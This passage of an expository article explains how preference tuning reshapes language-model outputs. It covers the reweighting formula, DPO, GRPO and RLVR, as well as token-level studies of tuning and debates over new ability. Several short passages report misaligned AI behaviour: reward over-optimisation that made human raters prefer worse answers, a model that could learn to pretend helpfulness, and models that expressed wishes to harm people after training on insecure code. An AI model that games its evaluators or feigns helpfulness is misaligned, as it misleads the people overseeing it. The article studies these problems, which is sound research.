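and the P(y) must sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. The derivative with respect to P(y) must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β × (log(P(y) / P₀(y)) + 1) = a constant

Solving for log P(y) gives

log P(y) = log P₀(y) + r(y)/β + another constant

and raising *e* to the power of both sides gives the central result:

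P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal tuned model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

Take a prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Tuned, β = 2 | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
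|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × 2.718 and 0.05 × 7.389, which add up to 1.749. Dividing by that total gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Halving β squares the multipliers, so C, the least probable answer at the start, becomes the most probable.

The ideal model at β = 1 doesn't give C every time because that would score lower on the objective than leaving the model unchanged. Always giving C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 3.00, for a net of −1.00. The unchanged model earns 0.35 with no penalty. The probabilities in the table earn 0.81 and incur a penalty of 0.25, for a net of 0.56, which is the highest possible.

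Unlike temperature, preference training can change which candidate ranks first, because it adds r(y)/β to the log-probability of each answer. But a rare answer needs a large reward to overtake a common one. At β = 1, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than its rival needs a reward nearly 14 higher to become equally likely.

### A weighting without a separate part

Mathematically, this is a weighting, since it multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model, P₀, by exp(r/β), a factor that depends on the answer's reward. Training changes the network's parameters until its next-token probabilities, multiplied together across an answer's tokens, give a result close to P(y). The tuned model does not compute P₀ and exp(r/β) as separate steps, and it could not compute Z, which requires a sum over every possible answer. Recovering P₀ requires the starting model's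 file.

However, developers can build the two-part machine. Korbak and colleagues point out that software can approach the same target without training, while the model writes. The simplest such method discards some answers and draws again. In the example with β = 1, a program could draw answers from the starting model and keep every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. Its answers would then have exactly the same probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. It would need about four draws per answer on average, and it would need the rewards every time.

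A user who sees only the answers could not distinguish this program from a tuned model. Users therefore cannot tell from how often a closed chatbot gives each answer whether a weighting is in its parameters or in the software around it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the separate reward model from training. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), begins by solving the formula for the reward:

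r(y) = β × log(P(y) / P₀(y)) + β × log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. When one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, Z cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

implicit reward of *y* = β × log(tuned probability of *y* / starting probability of *y*)

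For the three answers at β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44, which are 1 apart, like the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, they are −0.83, 0.17 and 1.17, also 1 apart. Comparing the ideal tuned model with its starting point therefore recovers the rewards that produced it, up to an added constant.

DPO puts these implicit rewards into the loss that would otherwise train a reward model:

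loss = log(1 + exp(implicit reward of rejected answer − implicit reward of preferred answer))

At the start, the two models are identical, every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The size of the update depends on how badly the implicit rewards misorder the pair, so pairs that are clearly in the right order have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the method without this scaling could make the model degenerate. Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can also fall when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

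In the DPO paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It needed no separate reward model and no new answers from the model during training. DPO therefore shows that a model's preferences need not come from a separate component that scores answers.

The implicit reward in "Direct Preference Optimization" is based on the ratio between the probabilities that a tuned model and its starting model give to an answer. Computing it requires running both models, although the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model", could suggest that the network contains a hidden scorer. The same calculation works for any tuned model and its starting model, whatever the training was. If supervised fine-tuning on French text made a model more likely to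 write in French, French answers would have high implicit rewards too, even though nobody had compared any answers.

### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program gives a reward of 1 if the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls the dominant way to train reasoning models.

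The standard algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used for its reasoning model R1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in a group of four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the comparison doesn't change the probabilities. The group average replaces the baseline that PPO's critic estimates.

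Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the exponential formula follows from the objective, whether the algorithm is PPO, GRPO or DPO. However, Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO's objective differs from the standard one in both its reward term and its penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers, which discards information about their size. In a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap between their rewards was large or tiny. The penalty behaves like a divergence averaged over the starting model's answers instead of the tuned model's.

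GRPO still multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's advantage, but the factor is not an exponential of the reward. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO would reproduce the standard formula if it used the usual penalty and skipped the division. They also note that at β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library, the outcome may depend far more on the reward than on the starting model.

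### Why right-or-wrong rewards can destroy variety

When right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the standard formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the right answers in the same proportions to one another. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates that a starting model that is right 10% of the time needs a β of 0.23 to reach 90%, while one that is right half the time needs 0.45. As β approaches zero, the ideal tuned model approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In one of his examples, five answers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are right. The filtered model gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

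Without the penalty, the reward doesn't distinguish the filtered model from other models that are always right. A model that always gives the same right answer earns an average reward of 1, and so does one that spreads its answers over every right solution. With the penalty, the second model scores higher because it stays closer to the starting model.

Real models often end up closer to giving one right answer almost every time than to spreading their answers over all the right ones in the original proportions. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR made models more likely to be right on a single try but less likely to find a right answer in many tries, sometimes less likely than the base model. He attributes this to the gap between the ideal and what training can reach. Giving one right answer is easy to learn, because the network only has to memorise one sequence of tokens. To keep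 the original proportions, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers diverge, and it may be unable to do so exactly. When β is very small, even a slight gain in the share of right answers outweighs any loss of similarity to the starting model, so training favours giving one answer.

To show this, Dymetman built a model small enough to calculate exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. Of the 27 possible sequences, nine count as correct because their first and last tokens match. The tuned model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.5, it spread its output over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, three sequences that repeat a single token (000, 111 and 222) had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. The filtered model would have given about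 49% to the other six correct sequences, which the tuned model had almost stopped producing.

Dymetman found parameters that brought the same small model closer to the filtered model than the collapsed version was. Matching the filtered model would require moving 0.37 of the probability, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed version. A model that used both earlier tokens could represent the filtered model exactly, but even it collapsed at small β when training began from the starting model. Training it first at a moderate β reduced the problem.

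Dymetman describes his general argument as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee, and a model with 27 possible outputs can't show how much of the lost variety in real reasoning models comes from this cause. He favours training methods that measure the distance to the filtered model in the opposite direction, which rewards covering all the right answers. He cites encouraging experiments with these methods, including work in a 2026 paper he co-wrote.

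### Missing penalties and mistaken rewards

Some RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty. Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that recommend this on the grounds that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, β is zero, and the exponential formula gives no definite target because it divides by β. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that in planning problems, the variety of outputs keeps declining without the penalty. With the penalty, a reasonably capable starting model keeps some of its variety, but its accuracy on the training problems is lower. This trade-off may explain why researchers disagree about the penalty, which can also hold back a model that starts out weak.

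Even without the penalty, developers can limit the change by stopping training early, and PPO restricts how far the model moves in each step. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) regard both as implicit forms of the penalty, although they don't believe the exact mathematical result carries over.

The formula can also hold perfectly and still lead to bad answers, because it contains the reward that the reward model gives and not the one people would give on reflection. Suppose the reward model is wrong about C, which it scores at 2 although its true value is −1. The same three-answer example then develops like this:

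| | Start | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the reward model | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| Average true value | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.17 |

At first both numbers improve, because B also becomes more common. Then C takes over, and the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Dalvi cites a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which human evaluators came to like a model's answers and code better during RLHF, although the model was getting worse at the tasks.

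An explicit KL penalty limits the damage by limiting how much the model changes, but it may do no more than that. Hubinger and colleagues report an experiment in which Gao and colleagues compared an explicit penalty with simply stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting model, the penalty produced higher scores from the reward model but no gain in true reward. RLVR replaces the fallible reward model with a checking program, but that program can only check what someone has programmed it to check, such as the final number in a calculation.

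### Whether a tuned model still predicts

Writers disagree about whether "next-token predictor" still describes a model after this training. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, says that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are "not, in fact, simply next-token predictors". Dalvi reaches the same conclusion from the training objective, which has three terms. Only one, which uses pretraining text, directly trains the model to predict. The KL penalty arguably does so indirectly, by keeping the model close to a predictor. The reward term scores a finished answer by how much people will like it. Dalvi compares the tuned model to a chess program, which also gives each possible move a probability as a guide to what it should play.

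The best argument on this side is that a tuned model's probabilities need not match frequencies in any collection of text. One can check a base model's probabilities by counting what comes next in real text. In the three-answer example, the ideal tuned model at β = 0.5 gives C a probability of 0.52, but C need not follow that prompt 52% of the time in any text. The figure depends on a reward scale and a β that a developer chose. The calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues fit this view, since models that were reliably calibrated before further training were not afterwards.

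Korbak and colleagues use the exponential formula to argue the opposite, that a tuned model still predicts, but under an added assumption. Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescaling. The formula has the same form, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A prompt also adds an assumption. Ending a question with "A:" makes "Charles" far more probable, and the model is still a predictor. Tuning supplies a condition that would be hard to write into a prompt. The filtered model is the clearest case, because its probabilities are exactly those the starting model would give if the answer were known to be right.

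They also argue that the updating, rather than the reward maximisation, accounts for the success of RLHF. Their evidence is that maximising reward without a penalty makes models degenerate, while methods that fit a model to a target distribution without any reinforcement learning perform about as well as RLHF.

Marks and colleagues support a version of this view with evidence about behaviour. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of characters, and that post-training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant, while the model continues to work by simulating characters. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if training also acts as evidence about what sort of character would write such code, but it is puzzling if training only raises the reward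 for insecure code. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code, the broader change in behaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely their account explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

The exponential formula alone cannot settle the dispute, because it would fit equally well a model that no longer predicted at all and pursued some goal of its own. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the formula can represent any set of rewards that fits the Bradley-Terry formula. One can also work backwards from any tuned model to find rewards that would have produced it. The Bayesian reading is also weaker for training recipes without a KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues point out that removing the penalty amounts to an infinitely strong update, as if the reward were certainly true.

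Part of the dispute is about wording. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander reports that some of Piper's readers accepted her facts but called the later training just extra layers on top of a prediction machine. The tuned model has no extra layers, so this is wrong as a description of the network. Alexander thinks the dispute confuses levels of description, and that people are also predictors at the level where the label fits an AI.

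Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that RLHF produces a predictor working under an added condition, a claim they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. To predict text by people who pursue goals, a base model needs some ability to work out how to reach a goal, and reinforcement learning might instead train the model to use that ability to earn reward directly. If the hypothesis is true, developers can hope to make a model safer by choosing a better condition, though they may not know which condition training produced. A model rewarded for helpfulness might have learned to predict a helpful AI, or an AI that is pretending to be helpful. If the hypothesis is false, changing the condition may not alter what the model pursues. All these possibilities could produce the same answers during training and different ones in situations that training did not cover.

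## How much tuning changes, token by token

The formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies the probability of each whole answer by a weight. But a network computes probabilities only for the next token, so tuning has to change those probabilities, either a little at every token or a lot at a few. To find out which happens in an open model, researchers can run the base and tuned versions on the same text and compare their next-token probabilities.

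The researchers first have the tuned model write an answer. At each position, they give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and record the base model's probabilities for the next token. If the tuned model began with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model has to continue from those words, even if it would never have started that way.

The simplest comparison is to look up how high the tuned model's token ranks in the base model's list. A finer measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

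average(*v*) = (base probability of *v* + tuned probability of *v*) / 2

divergence = ½ × KL(base, average) + ½ × KL(tuned, average)

KL is the same divergence as in the training penalty, computed here over the possible next tokens. Its value depends on which model comes first, and it can become infinite when a cutoff such as top-p has set some tokens to zero. The Jensen-Shannon version has neither problem, and ranges from 0 if the two distributions are identical to log 2, or about 0.69, if they have no token in common. A small value can still reflect a noticeable change. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, adding 1 to B's logit raised its probability from 0.245 to 0.468, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.028.

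### What chat training changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared how base models and their tuned versions rank possible next tokens, using 1,000 prompts. The main pair was Llama-2-7b, an open base model from Meta, and its chat version, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The chat model answered using greedy decoding. On average, 77.7% of its tokens were also the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Two other pairs of similar size, whose tuned models had received only supervised fine-tuning, also had few tokens outside the top three.

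Most of the tuned model's tokens that ranked lower in the base model reflected an assistant's style. They included "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", openings of lists such as "Here are some", and words that begin a refusal or a warning, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The facts mostly came from the base model. In an answer about the Chihuahua, nearly all the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length were also the base model's top choice.

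The differences were also largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's token ranked higher than fifth on average in the base model's list. Towards the end of long answers, the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

Lin and colleagues read this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* earlier in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The evidence in *LIMA* was only indirect. A 65-billion-parameter model tuned on just 1,000 example answers compared surprisingly well with ChatGPT.

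### Getting the same style from a prompt

If tuning only supplies a style, a prompt should be able to supply it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and puts a fixed 1,011-token text before the user's question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with answers in ChatGPT's style. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, go through numbered points and end with a summary. One of the questions is about torturing a friend, and its answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive suggestions.

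GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Base model, simple template | Base model with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt closed most of the gap between the weakest base model and its tuned version, and put the two stronger base models slightly ahead of theirs. On safety alone, Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 with the simple template, 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight, while the chat model scored 5.00. Human annotators compared pairs of answers and agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time, so differences as small as 0.07 mean little. Clarity and engagement together also make up a third of the average,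 which favours a method that copies style.

Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing tuning with URIAL everywhere. They say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. They also found that tuning can affect what a model gets right as well as how it talks, although both examples here show a loss of accuracy. With URIAL, the Mistral base model correctly said Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, but the tuned version said it had not. They also cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on one set of examples lowered a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3.

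### What reasoning training changes

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team applied the finer measure to RLVR in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained using different RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL uses GRPO and limits the change fairly tightly, while DAPO has no KL penalty and lets the probabilities of rewarded tokens rise further in a single step. Each model generated 32 answers to every problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

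Under SimpleRL, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions, and under DAPO at more than 83%. The base model solved 8% of the 2024 problems, the SimpleRL model 26% and the DAPO model 45%. Tuning also changed few positions in a Mistral model, in a Qwen3 model with a much longer training run, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Supervised fine-tuning had a much broader effect than RLVR. The team tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 worked answers distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The tuned model differed from the base model at many more positions, throughout the answer, and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. The difference makes sense because RLVR rewards answers the model wrote itself, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from elsewhere. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and training steps, the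 32B model's parameters changed by about 0.3% of their total size under reinforcement learning and about 0.7% under supervised fine-tuning. For a 7B model, the figures were about 0.3% and 1.9%.

As in chat models, the divergence was highest on average near the start of an answer. It rose again slightly at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Numerals and mathematical operators mostly kept their probabilities. Connecting words and words that direct the reasoning changed more often, but this depended on the context. For example, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at changed positions, although its probabilities barely changed in the vast majority of places. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain, while DAPO sometimes reversed choices the base model had been confident about.

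Even where the distributions differed strongly (a divergence above 0.1), the first choice after tuning was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time under SimpleRL and more than 80% of the time under DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The researchers caution that these rare cases may still matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them.

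### Swapping a few tokens

*Sparse but Critical* tests whether the changed tokens cause the better results by combining two models to generate one answer. This test is needed because differences in probability alone do not establish cause. At each position, the software computes both models' distributions. It draws the next token from the tuned model if the divergence is above a threshold (0.03 in one of the main runs) and from the base model otherwise. A reverse version uses the tuned model by default and inserts tokens from the base model. The counts below exclude cases where the inserted token was the same as the one the default model had already chosen.

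| Problems and recipe | Direction | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Tuned tokens into base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base tokens into tuned | 29 (5%) | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Tuned tokens into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base tokens into tuned | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
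| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Tuned tokens into base | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base tokens into tuned | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% | below 4% |

On the 2024 problems, about 38 tokens per answer were enough to give the base model the full benefit of SimpleRL, and about 29 were enough to remove that benefit. On the 2025 problems, the mixture did slightly better than the tuned model alone, possibly because it avoided some of that model's mistakes.

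The team also stopped swapping after a set number of tokens and let the default model finish. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Many of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a human reader, but the model continued differently after each one, and small early differences could lead to a different line of reasoning.

The base model could not have found these 38 places by itself. To decide where to step in, the software had to run the tuned model at every position, and that model then supplied the token. So the experiment shows that the base model can carry out a good solution when something else makes certain choices for it. Making those choices is what the training added. (Software that steers one model with another while it writes is also a practical technique.)

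Because the changed positions seem to matter so much, the researchers tested whether training works better when it concentrates on them. With DAPO on a 7B model, this raised average accuracy on three sets of problems from 42.5% to 45.1%. Concentrating on the positions that were changing least raised it to 44.9%, so the gain does not show that training should favor the fast-changing tokens.

### Whether few changes mean a superficial effect

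Token counts alone are not enough to conclude that tuning changes the base model only superficially, even if it leaves four tokens in five unchanged.

In these comparisons, the base model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has written so far. If the tuned model gives a 50-token refusal to a request that the base model would have fulfilled, the base model can easily predict the rest once "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has begun. The two models might agree on 47 of the 50 tokens, or 94%, even though the base model alone would have given the user instructions. This effect probably explains part of the fall in divergence that Lin and colleagues measured over the course of an answer. Their prompting test also suggests this, since 1,011 tokens of context made the same base model behave like an assistant.

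Tuning can also change the probabilities a lot without changing the model's first choice. If the base model gives "yes" 0.51 and "no" 0.49, and the tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the position counts as unchanged in a ranking test. Greedy decoding would produce "yes" both times, but with plain sampling, "no" would drop from about half of all answers to one in a hundred. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.19, well above the Qwen team's threshold for a strong change. At around 30% of the strongly changed positions in their study, the tuned model's first choice was the same as the base model's.

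Small changes also add up over a long answer. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* proves that the KL divergence between two models' complete answers is the sum of the average divergences at each position. At 0.005 per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token answer is 5. A typical answer from the tuned model is then about 150 times (*e*⁵) as probable under that model as under the base model, even though the two models' predictions may differ only slightly at each position.

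Tuning can raise a model's test scores a lot while its measured divergence from the starting model stays small. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on problems derived from computer programs. The smoothed KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004, while accuracy on their own test of exact, rule-based reasoning rose from 41.2% to 51.0%.

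The superficial alignment hypothesis holds up only as a claim about where the content comes from. The base model usually had the facts, and it usually had the tuned model's next token among its leading candidates. Tuning can still matter to users, since whether a chatbot refuses depends on a handful of tokens. The hypothesis also fits conversation better than reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also finds that much of the difference after chat tuning lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

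Tuning raises a token's probability in some contexts and leaves it unchanged in others, so the change must depend on what the network computes from the preceding text. A preference layer that gave certain words a fixed bonus would raise the probability of "However" wherever it might occur.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to use solutions it could already produce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. Much of it turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

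pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256 is 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly measures which problems it can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR does not extend the range of problems a model can solve, because tuned models solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt but fewer when both were given many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2025, GRPO raised pass@1 from 7.4% to 10.8% and lowered pass@256 from 53.3% to 46.7%. On the easier MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5% and pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%.

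The survey also cites a proof by Davis and Recht that a family of these algorithms can make no progress if the base model never produces a right answer. The reweighting formula gives the same result, because zero times any factor is zero. Real networks never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit depends on whether a right answer appears among the few answers sampled during training. Training on one problem can also improve the odds on another. According to the survey, supervised training on a stronger model's answers does raise pass@k at large *k*, which fits the idea that a model needs new material to gain new abilities.

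Bangera and Gupta (2026) provide recent evidence for this view in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal vectors, to detect reasoning mistakes planted in the problems. The probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the network's internal representation of mistakes did not become any clearer. The clearest internal change was at the final answer token.

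But the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge. Others could count the fall in unsolved problems, from 5.5% to 3.1%, as new ability. Because the base model already solved 94.5% of the problems, it is hard to tell from this test whether tuning added ability or drew on knowledge the model already had.

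The opposing view, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, goes back to another 2025 paper, *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues have since suggested how this expansion could occur while pass@256 falls. RLVR typically samples only about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated *p* is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of solutions and so put other problems out of reach. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two sets of test problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

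During ordinary RLVR, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so the same problem may look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next.

Changing the training gives stronger evidence. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where none of the eight answers was right, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. Their full method, which concentrates on such problems, reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model, but this is a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three test sets, the method only matched the base model's pass@256 or exceeded it by less than half a point.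 These results all come from one 7B model and one set of training problems. The researchers also think RLVR's early gains come partly from better presentation, because the checking program accepts answers only in an expected format.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looks for new ability inside the network instead. It identifies 13 internal features whose score for involvement in reasoning was indistinguishable from zero at the start of training and clearly positive at the end. The paper concludes that RLVR created them. A score near zero could also mean that a feature already existed but was too weak to detect, just as pass@256 can miss rare successes.

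Part of the disagreement disappears once single steps are distinguished from whole solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates abilities by improving small steps that the model can already do sometimes, until they combine into solutions that the base model could not reach. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6. It solves the whole problem about four times in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is less than 1%. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model solves the problem on 36% of first attempts. The training only made steps the base model could already do more reliable, but measured by pass@256, the model has gained a new ability.

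A small experiment shows that reweighting alone can have a large effect. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to multiply rows of numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed the multiplication one number at a time, and the rest gave only the result. The networks learned the long method and used it a quarter of the time. Otherwise they gave a short answer that was no more accurate than a random guess. Under greedy decoding, they always gave a short answer and were right half the time, even after millions of examples.

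Let *q* be the share of worked examples. The long method always begins with the first number in the row, and a random short answer is that same number half the time. After writing that number, the network either continues, with weight *q*, or stops, with weight (1 − *q*)/2. Continuing is more probable only if *q* is above 1/3. If *q* is 1/4, stopping is more probable, with a weight of 0.375 against 0.25 for continuing.

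Reinforcement learning moves the network past this threshold quickly. Suppose training keeps only answers with the right result. All the long answers survive but only half the short ones, so the long share rises from 25% to 40% in one round, and greedy decoding switches to the long method. In the experiments, accuracy on 50 numbers rose from chance to 100% after a small number of further examples. The network could already do the task before this training, but anyone testing it with greedy decoding would have concluded that it couldn't.

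On present evidence, RLVR mostly changes how likely these models are to produce outputs they could already write, but it also lets them solve some problems that were practically out of reach before. The pass@256 experiments used models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, so they do not establish how much a larger model would gain from longer training.

### What tuning does to confidence

The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested lost their calibration on the meaning of short answers after further training. The studies of RLVR suggest one way this can happen.

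In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with two possible answers each, a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 every time. The top answer is right on 60 questions, so the model is calibrated. If it samples its answers, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If training then raises the top answer's probability to 0.95 without changing which answer is on top, sampled accuracy rises to 59%. But the model is now 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time.

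Training on checked answers can avoid this if it also teaches the model to prefer the right answer on questions it has not seen, but that improvement may stop before training ends. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% after the fifth pass, while accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. They did not measure calibration, but a model that keeps concentrating its probability without becoming more accurate on new problems will tend to become overconfident.

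A model can depart from the frequencies of its training text and still have justified confidence. Tsilivis and colleagues found that their networks were calibrated about length after pretraining, because they used the long method as often as the training data did. Reinforcement learning ended that match but made the networks right every time, which justified near-certainty in the answer. Post-training can therefore improve or worsen the match between confidence and accuracy, depending on what the model becomes more confident about.

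These findings concern the probabilities a network computes, or the share of its samples that agree. A chatbot's statement that it is "90% sure" is itself generated text, and training can change how often the model writes it independently of how often its answers are right.

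## Where preferences are represented inside the network

Tuning raises the probability of some tokens only in certain contexts. The context reaches the final matrix as a vector, so whatever distinguishes those contexts must already be in the residual stream. Researchers can record these vectors in open models, look for a pattern that correlates with a preference, and alter the vectors to see how the output changes.

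### Reading a vector and changing it

A probe is a simple formula that estimates a property from one of the network's vectors. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the vector at one token position after one layer, *w* is a list of coefficients of the same length, *b* is a constant, and the dot stands for the inner product. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on examples for which they already know the property, then test the formula on new ones. The final matrix computes each logit in much the same way. But the probe is the researchers' addition, and the model runs without it.

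The coefficients also define a direction in the space of possible vectors, and adding a positive multiple of *w* to *x* raises the score. In steering, software adds such a multiple to the residual stream while the model runs, and the researchers check whether the output changes.

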